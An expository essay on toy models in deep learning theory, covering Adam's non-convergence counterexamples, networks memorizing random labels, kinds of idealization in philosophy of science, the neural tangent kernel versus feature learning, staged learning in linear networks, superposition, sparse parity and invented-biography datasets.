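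Nobody trains networks with β₂ = 0.1. At the common default of 0.999, v hardly changes within a cycle, and Adam goes to −1 when C = 3. Reddi and colleagues therefore also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret stays above zero. In these problems, the large gradient appears less often than once every three steps. In their simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again ended at +1.

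Heilman and Mohanty (2026) have since removed the condition on β₁ in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They show that the three-step problem is enough for any settings, if C exceeds 2 by a small enough amount. Their result also covers the newer optimizer Muon and AdamW, the variant used for Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Choosing the settings before or after the problem

Adam nevertheless trains networks well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain this by the order in which one makes the choices. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then build a problem on which those values fail. A practitioner has a dataset first and tunes β₁ and β₂ to it. The two results are compatible:

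- For every β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
- For every class of problems, there is a threshold such that Adam converges if β₂ is above it and β₁ < √β₂.

Each class of problems sets the number n of batches the data are divided into, and limits how abruptly the gradients can change and how much they can differ between batches. The problem with C = 3 illustrates the effect of β₂, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.999 removes Adam's failure. In the theorem, convergence means that Adam approaches points where the gradient is zero, or a region around them if the gradients differ between batches there. A point with zero gradient is not necessarily the best one.

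Zhang and colleagues also tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two standard image datasets. Training error was low for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times higher when both values were small. On a toy function in the style of Reddi and colleagues, the error was about 70 times higher in the bad region of β values, so the weakness was real but much smaller on the image datasets than on the toy function.

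However, their theorem doesn't show that the usual settings are safe. From measurements on the image datasets, they estimate that the proof requires 1 − β₂ to be on the order of 1/n³. With a thousand batches, that is about a billionth, ignoring constants, whereas the default is a thousandth. They acknowledge this gap, though the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The main evidence that Adam works at ordinary settings is still that people use it successfully.

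The counterexample did change the theory by exposing the mistake in the original proof, which assumed that the effective step size α(t)/√v(t) never grows. It also prompted a series of new optimizers. Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so that the small gradients in the toy can no longer outweigh the large one. Phuong and Phong (2019) then found a mistake in AMSGrad's convergence proof and supplied a new proof in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*.

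Practice changed much less, and Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which satisfy the condition in Reddi and colleagues' theorem. The most useful practical advice came from the reply, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which recommends raising β₂ when Adam performs badly, especially with small batches.

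### An existence proof: networks that fit random labels

Large networks often have more weights than training examples, which should make memorizing easy, yet they generalize. One explanation was that the networks were effectively simpler than they looked. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much such networks can memorize. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on these labels without changing the settings.

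A small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100 percent accuracy on the randomly labelled training images. Its test accuracy was 9.78 percent, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent accuracy in training, but it reached 85.75 percent on the test images. Random labels lengthened training only by a small factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels.

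Zhang and colleagues also gave an existence proof in the mathematician's sense. For any n distinct data points with d components each, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs. The construction is short:

1. Choose d weights that project the data onto a line so that no two points coincide, and number the points from left to right.
2. Give the network n neurons, each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Place the first threshold just before the first point, the second between the first and second points, and so on.
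3. At the first point only the first neuron is active, so its output weight can be set to give the desired value there. At the second point only the second neuron is new, so its output weight can correct whatever error remains. Continue to the last point.

For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so the experiment was needed to show that ordinary training finds such weights in a standard network.

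The experiment ruled out a family of explanations. Classical theory bounds the test error by the training error plus a term for the complexity of the set of functions that the network can compute. One measure of this complexity, Rademacher complexity, is essentially how well those functions can fit random labels. If they can fit almost any labels, the bound is too loose to be useful. Bounds based on the VC dimension, another measure of what a class of functions can fit, have the same problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the effective class of functions were simple, the network would have failed to fit the random labels, and its training error would have been high.

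Uniform stability fails too. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network, but it ignores the labels, so any guarantee based on it must be the same for both versions of the dataset. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. The guarantee must allow for a gap that large, so it cannot explain why the gap with true labels is only about 14 points.

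Explicit regularization, such as weight decay or training on randomly cropped images, was not the main reason either. Using both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where removing all such measures reduced test accuracy from about 78 to 60 percent, which is still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

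Explanations that depend on the labels, or on which of the many possible solutions training finds, remained possible. Zhang and colleagues discuss linear models with more weights than examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly, and SGD started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, or overall size. This implicit regularization might partly explain why deep networks generalize. But it doesn't fully explain generalization even in linear models. On a dataset of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

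### From "can happen" to "does happen"

Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can fail to converge because v, its running average of squared gradients, loses the influence of large gradients too quickly. In their abstract, they call this "one cause for such failures", referring to failures to converge that people had observed in applications such as learning with very many possible outputs. That is a how-actually claim about those applications, but the proof establishes only that the mechanism is possible.

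They have some support for the stronger claim, since they report that in such applications a few batches typically produce large, informative gradients, as in the toy model. But their experiments on real data compare the losses of Adam and AMSGrad on standard image tasks, and a lower loss for AMSGrad on those tasks doesn't show why Adam failed in other applications. To support the claim, someone would have to take one of the failed runs, check that v was shrinking the effect of rare large gradients, and show that a longer memory made the run converge. Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful, and write that it is "not unrealistic to imagine" cases where the problem at least slows convergence.

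Readers can make the same mistake with random labels if they conclude from a network's ability to memorize a whole dataset that it does little else when it learns from real data. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose gradually with the share of random ones. The networks were therefore also learning the pattern in the correct labels.

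Even a network trained entirely on random labels may do more than memorize. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled images and then on new ones. In some conditions the earlier training helped with the new task, which would be hard to explain if the networks had stored only arbitrary pairs of images and labels. In other conditions it hurt performance, because the later layers had become too specialized.

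## Choosing which features of real networks to leave out or distort

A toy model meant to explain or predict a large network's behaviour has to resemble the network more closely than one used as a counterexample, so the researcher needs a reason for each feature left out or distorted. Philosophers call these deliberate distortions idealizations. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts them by their justification.

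In a Galilean idealization, the scientist distorts the target because the calculation would otherwise be too hard, and expects to correct the distortion later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without air resistance, but had no vacuum, so he used the medium with the least resistance he could find. In a minimalist idealization, the scientist keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. Theorists often explain Boyle's gas law by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure this doesn't affect the result, so the assumption doesn't need to be corrected later.

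Multiple-models idealization means building several models that contradict one another, because no single model can serve every aim equally well. Weisberg's example is the National Weather Service, which bases its forecasts on three such models. Rohwer and Rice (2013) explain in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* that the kinds of idealization differ in the modeller's goal and justification, so the same false assumption can be Galilean in one study and minimalist in another.

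### Galilean idealization: infinitely wide networks

The width of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, between input and output. Nobody can solve the training equations of a realistic network, but they become much simpler as the width goes to infinity. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single number x as its input:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

Here φ is the nonlinear operation, and the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation one. A sum of n terms with random signs has a typical size of about √n, so dividing by √n keeps the output roughly the same size however wide the network is.

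The gradient of f with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ φ′(uᵢx) x/√n. If the learning rate does not depend on n, one update changes each uᵢ by an amount of order 1/√n, about 0.01 for ten thousand neurons. Each change in uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the output multiplies it by vᵢ again. Since vᵢ² is never negative, the contributions add up instead of cancelling when φ is an increasing function. There are n of them, each of size 1/√n × 1/√n, so the output still changes by an amount of order one.

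At infinite width, then, the hidden neurons stay as they were at initialization while the output learns. After an update on the example (x′, y), the output at x is

f_new(x) = f_old(x) − η K(x, x′) L′(f_old(x′), y)

where L′ is the slope of the loss and K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how far an update on x′ moves the output at x. K depends on the architecture but not on the data, and it stays fixed throughout training. This is the linearized network discussed earlier, and theorists call the regime "lazy".

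The NTK limit let theorists solve long-standing problems about why training works, but it removed a network's ability to learn reusable internal representations. Developers rely on this ability when they pretrain a network on a large body of data and then adapt it to a new task. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved that pretraining in the NTK limit gives no better starting point for a new task than random weights. Their example was Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word and is often tested on analogies such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?" The vectors from the NTK limit were essentially random. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

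### Correcting the scale instead of the width

Theorists can correct this by returning to a finite width, or they can keep the width infinite, divide the output by n instead of √n, and multiply the learning rate by n. The gradient of f with respect to uᵢ is then of order 1/n, so with the larger learning rate uᵢ changes by an amount of order one.

| Quantity | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n, learning rate multiplied by n |
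|---|---|---|
| Output before training | order 1 | order 1/√n, so zero in the limit |
| Change in a hidden neuron after one update | order 1/√n | order 1 |
| Change in the output after one update | order 1 | order 1 |

Yang and Hu worked out the corresponding scaling for deeper networks, which they call the Maximal Update Parametrization. (Developers now also use it to tune settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one.) In the Word2Vec test, the new infinite-width limit did better than both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. So the features froze because of how theorists had scaled the weights and the learning rate on the way to the limit, not because the width was infinite.

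Yang and Hu also showed that there is no intermediate case between learning features and following a fixed kernel. They considered every scheme that scales the weights, their initial spread and the learning rate by powers of the width n, and excluded those in which training blows up or leaves the function unchanged. In the remaining schemes, the last hidden layer changes by an amount of order n^(−r). The network learns features if r = 0 and follows a fixed kernel if r > 0. The theorem assumes particular smooth nonlinearities and a training time that does not grow with the width. It fails for a linear network with one hidden layer in which only the first layer is trained, because that network learns features while following a fixed kernel.

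The common default settings in software such as PyTorch also lead to a fixed kernel at infinite width when the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable. Real networks with these settings still learn features because their width is finite. Even a small network can be lazy, as Simon and colleagues showed by repeating an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and turned towards the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved.

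### What frozen features cost in data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how much the lazy idealization distorts. They trained an image-recognition network, its linearization and its infinite-width NTK to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic pictures. In each case the test error fell roughly as m^(−β), where m is the number of training images and a larger β means that extra data help more.

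| Model | β | Factor by which the data must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 |
| Linearization of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 |

The last column is 2^(1/β). Because the exponents differ, someone who used the NTK to plan data collection would overestimate the data needed, and the overestimate would grow as the target error fell. Networks with a quarter of the original width and with sixteen times that width both had exponents near 0.28, still well above the NTK's.

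With 4,000 training images, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then reduced it, bringing the network closer to the NTK. This shows that the mathematical equivalence applies to networks unlike those in use, since it requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, and in practice the width is nearly always much smaller. The result does not show that wide networks are bad in general, because Vyas and colleagues deliberately used the scaling that freezes features at infinite width. They also tried replacing the initial kernel with one taken from the network after training on a fixed number of examples, but its exponent was still worse than the network's. They claim only that the gap appears in some settings, not on every dataset.

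The gap arises because the architecture fixes the kernel's features before the network has seen any data. If these features suit the task poorly, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains. A network that learns features can adapt them to the task.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the claim that the lazy regime lacks feature learning, arguing that one can define features that change during training even there, at infinite width. Part of the disagreement is about what "feature learning" means. Simon and colleagues report that the definition is much debated, but that everyone at least requires a network's hidden activations on a given input to change, which does not happen in the NTK limit. The new definition may prove useful, but it would not change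 the exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured. The lazy idealization may also be fairly accurate for some purposes. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linearization during fine-tuning.

### Minimalist idealization: a two-layer linear network

Networks often learn in stages, with long plateaus separated by sudden improvements. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) explains this with a network that has two layers of weights and no nonlinear operations. The paper assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous.

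The relation between inputs and outputs in the data then splits into separate modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns are associated. In data about living things, the mode that separates plants from animals would typically have a larger s than the one that separates mammals from birds, because it accounts for more of the data.

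Let b and c be the strengths with which the first and second layers carry a mode, so that the whole network carries it with strength a = bc. If the modes do not interfere with one another at the start, gradient descent gives

τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each layer's growth is proportional to the strength of the other, so when both are weak, neither grows much. If b = c, the two equations combine into

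da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to grow from a₀ to a is

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

For a starting strength of a₀ = 0.000001, which Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 reach these stages at the following times, in units of τ:

| Share of final strength | s = 4 | s = 1 |
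|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.63 | 5.81 |
| 50 percent | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| 90 percent | 2.17 | 8.01 |

The stronger mode is half learned about 5τ before the weaker one, in a little over a quarter of the time. At the learning rate of 0.0005 used in the simulations, it takes about 3,800 passes through the data, and the weaker mode takes 13,800. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has less than 0.01% of its final strength, which is why the loss falls in steps. As the starting strength shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the two times approaches four, the ratio of the singular values.

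A minimalist has to show that the features kept in the model are the ones that matter. Removing one layer is a simple test. For a single layer of weights, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode starting from zero reaches half its final strength at 0.69τ, regardless of s. The plateau and the staggered learning both disappear, so both depend on multiplying one layer by another. Small starting weights matter too. With a₀ = 0.1, the half-times are 0.46τ and 1.10τ, and most of the plateau is gone.

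The model also has to leave out only what makes no difference. Saxe and colleagues checked this by training a network with a nonlinear operation (tanh) on the same task, a set of 32 items with 1,000 features each, arranged in a branching hierarchy. Its learning curves resembled those of the linear network, so the nonlinear operation is irrelevant to staged learning on this dataset. The researchers warn that this probably depends on the task.

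Even a deep linear network computes only linear functions, so the model leaves out everything that depth adds to what a real network can represent. The convenient choice of initial weights also removes the competition between modes. In simulations that started from small random weights, where the modes do compete, learning took somewhat longer than the formula predicts, though the simulated and predicted curves remained close.

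Rohwer and Rice think some models fit none of Weisberg's kinds of idealization. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game from evolutionary biology, in which animals compete for a resource that raises fitness by V. Hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its fitness by C, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If C exceeds V, the population settles at a fraction V/C of hawks, so restraint can evolve without selection between groups. The model assumes an infinite, asexual population, but biologists have no reason to correct this because they are not trying to describe the causes at work in any actual species. Rohwer and Rice call this hypothetical pattern idealization. A linear network is also an example when a theorist uses it only to show that learning can happen in stages without nonlinear neurons. If the theorist then claims that the same cause produces the stages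 in a language model, the idealization becomes minimalist and needs additional evidence.

### Multiple models: three incompatible pictures of learning

Theorists use linearized networks, feature-learning limits and models with Gaussian data side by side. In the Gaussian models, the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve, and the correct answer depends on only a few of many directions. In a single-index model, for example, y = g(w·x), so y depends only on the position of x along one direction w. Theorists have proved that nonlinear networks can learn such tasks from fewer examples than kernel methods need, because the networks find the relevant directions.

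| Model | What theorists can calculate with it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized network | Test error on a given task, including tasks with realistic data | Changes in the hidden representations, and the data they save |
| Feature-learning limit | How hidden representations evolve in very wide networks | Differences between training runs, since the limit removes the effect of the random starting weights |
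| Gaussian-data model | How many examples a network needs to find the relevant directions | The structure of natural inputs, such as the edges in photographs |

These models contradict one another. The hidden representation is fixed in a linearized network and changes in a feature-learning limit, and a photograph is nothing like a draw from a bell curve. Weisberg's justification is that a model that gains in precision usually loses in generality, so a theorist with several aims may need several models. (Agreement between such models can also serve as evidence, but this justification does not require them to agree.)

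The philosopher Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, denies that multi-model idealization is a kind of idealization. He argues that Weisberg's account misdescribes the ensembles of models that climate scientists use, and he finds Weisberg's notion of minimalist idealization too minimal. The deep learning case gives his main claim some support. Each of the three models has its own distortions, which theorists introduced mostly for the Galilean reason of making the model solvable. Using the models side by side adds no further distortion.

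The case also fits Weisberg's definition imperfectly. He says that scientists who use multiple models do not expect a single best one, whereas Simon and colleagues hope for a unified framework and treat its absence as an open problem. Part of the conflict disappears once a theorist says which networks each model describes. In the experiment with 200 neurons, the same network could be lazy or learn features, depending on the scale of its output.

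### Whether an idealization must be removable

In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), the usual starting point for this debate, Ernan McMullin argued that scientists justify an idealized model by putting back what it left out. One of his examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity even though the electron moves fast enough for relativity to have a small but measurable effect. When Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativistic effects, the new model predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it matched Bohr's results for slow electrons. Bohr's successes had therefore not depended on ignoring relativity.

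The philosopher John Earman turned this idea into a rule that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when one removes the idealizations. Pretraining is useless in the NTK limit but benefits networks of practical width, so by Earman's rule its uselessness in the limit is not a genuine effect.

An idealization can be tested by experiment even when a derivation depends on it. Infinite width is an example. It makes the activations in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. The exact equation for f depends on this, so a theorist who makes the width finite loses the equation along with the false assumption. This seems to support Rice's objection that nobody can separate the false part of such a model from the true part. But the objection is about the mathematics, and researchers can still train a finite network and compare it with the limit, as Vyas and colleagues did.

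In *Deidealization* (2019), Knuuttila and Morgan also reject the idea that deidealizing a model simply reverses the steps of idealizing it. They argue that scientists rarely start from a complete description of the target and simplify it, and that adding an omitted factor usually changes the rest of the model. Their first point is weaker for neural networks, because researchers have the full specification of a network, though they lack a simple description of its data. The linear network supports their second point. Its modes evolve separately only because it is linear, so when Saxe and colleagues added tanh, they had to redefine a mode's strength in terms of the correlation between the network's inputs and outputs. Similarly, theorists restored feature learning at infinite width by changing the output scale and the learning rate together, without removing the original distortion, the infinite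 width.

Weisberg takes Galilean idealization to aim at a complete representation of the target. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) reply that physicists never have such a representation, so this aim cannot justify their models. For example, Sommerfeld's model of the atom still treated the proton as having no internal structure. Luo and Chua ask only that scientists show that a model is close to something more realistic within a stated range of conditions. They distinguish changes within a model, comparisons between models, and comparisons with measurements.

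All of these checks are possible for infinite width. A theorist can calculate how fast the changes in the hidden neurons shrink as the width n grows, compare the lazy limit with the feature-learning one, or measure the exponents of trained networks. Luo and Chua see such checks partly as a way to find where a model stops applying. Comparing width with the number of training examples shows roughly where the NTK applies, and most networks in use fall outside that range.

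Robert Batterman calls adding detail to a minimal model self-defeating, because the model explains by showing which details are irrelevant. He may be right about explanation, since adding tanh to the linear network would not make its account of staged learning clearer. But Saxe and colleagues had to train a network with tanh to learn that it made little difference on their task.

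## Designing the toy task

Saxe and colleagues could compare their tanh network with the linear one because they had built the dataset themselves and knew which patterns it contained. The designer of a toy task decides, before training anything, which checks of this kind will be possible. A good design meets seven criteria:

1. The phenomenon comes with a measurement. "The network learns suddenly" is hard to refute until someone says how large a drop in the loss, over how many updates, counts as sudden.
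2. The designer knows the correct computation, the ground truth. Otherwise nobody can tell a network that found the intended solution from one that found a different solution with the same accuracy.
3. Each suspected cause has a dial, a setting that changes that cause and as little else as possible. If two causes always change together, the result could be due to either.
4. Turning the cause off makes the phenomenon disappear. If the phenomenon survives, the researcher has credited the wrong cause.
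5. No shortcut solves the task. A high score means little if the network could have reached it without the ability under study.
6. Training is cheap enough to repeat with many random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the order of the data. A single run may be a fluke.
7. The researcher writes down what the toy implies for large networks before anyone tests them. Afterwards it is too easy to find some respect in which the two agree.

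Only the last of these requirements concerns the large network that the toy model stands in for, so a task can meet the other six without resembling anything that network does.

### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated features, or recognizable properties of the input. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a toy model to find out whether and when networks do this.

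Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so the toy task uses invented ones. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. The design assumes that real features are mostly absent (few words refer to Martin Luther King), that there are more useful features than neurons, and that some features matter more than others. To make features mostly absent, each xᵢ is set to zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

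The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the bias b is a constant added to each output. Column Wᵢ of the weight table W is the direction that stands for feature i. The loss is the squared error, added up over the inputs and weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

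L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Superposition is easy to measure here. The length of Wᵢ is close to one if the network stores feature i and close to zero if it does not. The angles between the columns show which features overlap.

Elhage and colleagues first put five features of differing importance into two dimensions. On dense inputs, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions, or 80 features in 20, also stored more features as sparsity rose.

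As a control, they trained the same network without the ReLU. It stored only the m most important features, however sparse the inputs were. This control meets the fourth criterion unusually well because the two networks differ in only one operation.

When Elhage and colleagues gave the network 400 equally important features to represent in 30 dimensions, it used half a dimension per stored feature over a wide range of sparsity, because pairs of features pointing in opposite directions worked so well. At other sparsities, individual features took up fractions such as 2/3, 3/4 or 2/5 of a dimension, which correspond to triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues found this geometry almost too elegant to be true, and they think it is probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

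### The smallest case by hand

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared trained networks with exact formulas for this case. The calculation below is this report's own and starts with two equally important features. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S.

One strategy is to keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = (1, 0). The network then rebuilds x₁ exactly, and its best guess for x₂ is the mean, p/2, which it can store in the bias. The cost is the variance of x₂. Since x₂² averages 1/3 when the feature is active, this is

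cost of dropping = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other strategy is to share the dimension, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The network stores only the difference x₁ − x₂, and its outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero. If both are active, with values of 0.7 and 0.2 for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform draws averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3, and both features are active with probability p²:

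cost of sharing = p²/3

Sharing is cheaper when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57.

| p | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

At 4/7 the better strategy switches to a very different set of weights, and the slope of the lower loss drops from 8/21 to 1/21. Elhage and colleagues found such abrupt changes both in their formulas and in trained networks, and they compare them to a phase change in physics.

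The importance dial works too. If the second feature has an importance I below one, sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4), so sharing wins when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

With I = 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.16. An unimportant feature is worth storing only if the features seldom occur together.

Without the ReLU, sharing never gives a lower loss than dropping a feature. Each output is then off by the value of the other feature, and even with the best bias the loss is twice that of dropping. Shrinking the weights to 1/√2 and −1/√2 only makes the two losses equal.

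The threshold of 4/7 is exact only for these two strategies. When both features are active, the outputs under sharing are never too high, so a small positive bias reduces the loss. Using the best bias, found numerically, raises the threshold to about 0.63. A trained network can adjust both its bias and its weights, so it should switch strategies a little above 4/7.

### What the superposition design leaves open

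For their diagram of the two-feature case, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. In the pentagon experiments, gradient descent often got stuck in a poor arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result. This is a sensible way to find the best arrangement, but it is less informative about what a single training run will typically produce.

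The design also assumes that features are represented as directions, so the toy model cannot show that networks represent them this way. The map from x to h is linear, and the network has to decode each feature with the same weights that encoded it. These constraints rule out many other ways of packing the features into h, which keeps the results easy to interpret.

Independence is another doubtful assumption, since real features often occur together, but Elhage and colleagues did vary how correlated the features were. Features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. With two sets of ten linked features in ten dimensions, the features within each set hardly overlapped. These results lead to a prediction that researchers can test in a language model, separately from whether superposition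 carries over: features that tend to appear in the same text should interfere with one another very little.

Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because changing it also changes the data. To learn how superposition affects the loss, a researcher needs to vary superposition while keeping the data fixed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) does this with weight decay, in a toy model with 1,000 features, and reports that weight decay is a good way to control how many features the network stores. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extended the basic design to the spurious connections between features that superposition may create.

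### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The designer chooses the k bits, and the network has to learn which ones they are. With k = 2, this is XOR. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) uses the task to study why networks sometimes acquire abilities abruptly.

Parity is an appealing toy task because it provably has no partial shortcut. Suppose the answer is the product of bits 3, 8 and 21, and a network has found bits 3 and 8. Their product agrees with the answer exactly half the time, because bit 21 is as likely to be −1 as +1, so knowing two of the three bits is no better than guessing. The size of the search depends on the number of input bits, n, and the number that determine the answer, k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits. If k = 1, the task becomes easy,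 since the right bit always agrees with the answer and every other bit agrees only half the time.

A network can still memorize a small training set, so the designer has to supply fresh examples or test on new ones. Runs take very little compute. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* repeated each setting 25 times, and some of its histograms cover a million runs. It tested many architectures and found that the weights made steady progress while the loss stayed flat. The paper also includes proofs for an idealized network.

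This is a better design than the superposition toy by most of the seven criteria, but it is much less realistic. Natural data are full of partial clues. For example, someone who has understood half a sentence can still guess the next word better than chance. Removing all these clues makes the task easy to analyse, but large networks probably rely on them. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* leaves open whether the findings apply to real tasks.

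### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wanted to know whether a language model that answers "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" extracted the fact from a biography or saw the same question in training. Researchers cannot tell which if the model was trained on web text. Filtering out the question does not help much, because a paraphrase or a French version may remain.

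Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each person's biography had one sentence per fact, built from one of about 50 templates. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the same series, puts the number of possible biographies at 50⁶ × 6! per person, or about 11 trillion. They trained networks on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half, so that a correct answer could not come from a memorized question.

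The dials were the number, wording and order of the biographies:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the held-out people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in random order | 96.6% |

Even the networks trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly. To find out what went wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's facts from the network's activations at various points in the text. When the network had been trained on one biography per person, the classifiers could barely identify the employer (about 2 percent accuracy) until just before it appeared in the text. The network had apparently learned to predict the employer from the facts stated before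 it, such as the birth date and the university, rather than from the name. When the network had been trained on five reworded and reordered versions of each biography, the classifiers could read all six facts almost as soon as the name appeared.

The single biography contained a shortcut that its designers had to discover by experiment. Testing on held-back people revealed a problem, but the designers needed the classifiers to identify it. The order of the sentences also explains most of the 9.7 percent, because the birth date always came straight after the name, and the networks got 33 percent of birth dates right but did poorly on the other facts.

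*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the design and gives three reasons. No fact follows from another, which separates recall from reasoning; the researcher controls the data exactly, though the text is natural language; and earlier work found that small networks trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large language models do. The last reason matters most for drawing conclusions about large models, because it concerns how the networks work and not just how well they perform. The first is not quite true of the original dataset, in which a person's city of work depended on the location of their employer's headquarters.

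### Solvability against realism

A task simple enough to solve exactly usually leaves out much of what makes the target interesting. Theorists can prove results about parity, but nobody has a formula for how a transformer learns 100,000 biographies. Superposition falls in between, with exact formulas for the smallest cases but only experiments once the features are correlated.

Making a toy dataset more realistic can also give the researcher less control over it. Allen-Zhu and Li made a second dataset by having the language model Llama write the biographies, which read much more like real ones. Llama already varied the order of the facts somewhat, so they did not run the separate test of sentence order on this version. They needed the artificial text to isolate the cause, and the realistic text to check that the main result did not depend on the templates.

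Simplifying real data is sometimes a better way to get both. Liu describes a project in which a student built a simple dataset that failed to reproduce a behaviour seen on real data. Making the dataset more complicated did not help. The team then noticed that the real data also had an adjustable parameter, which they could use to simplify it.

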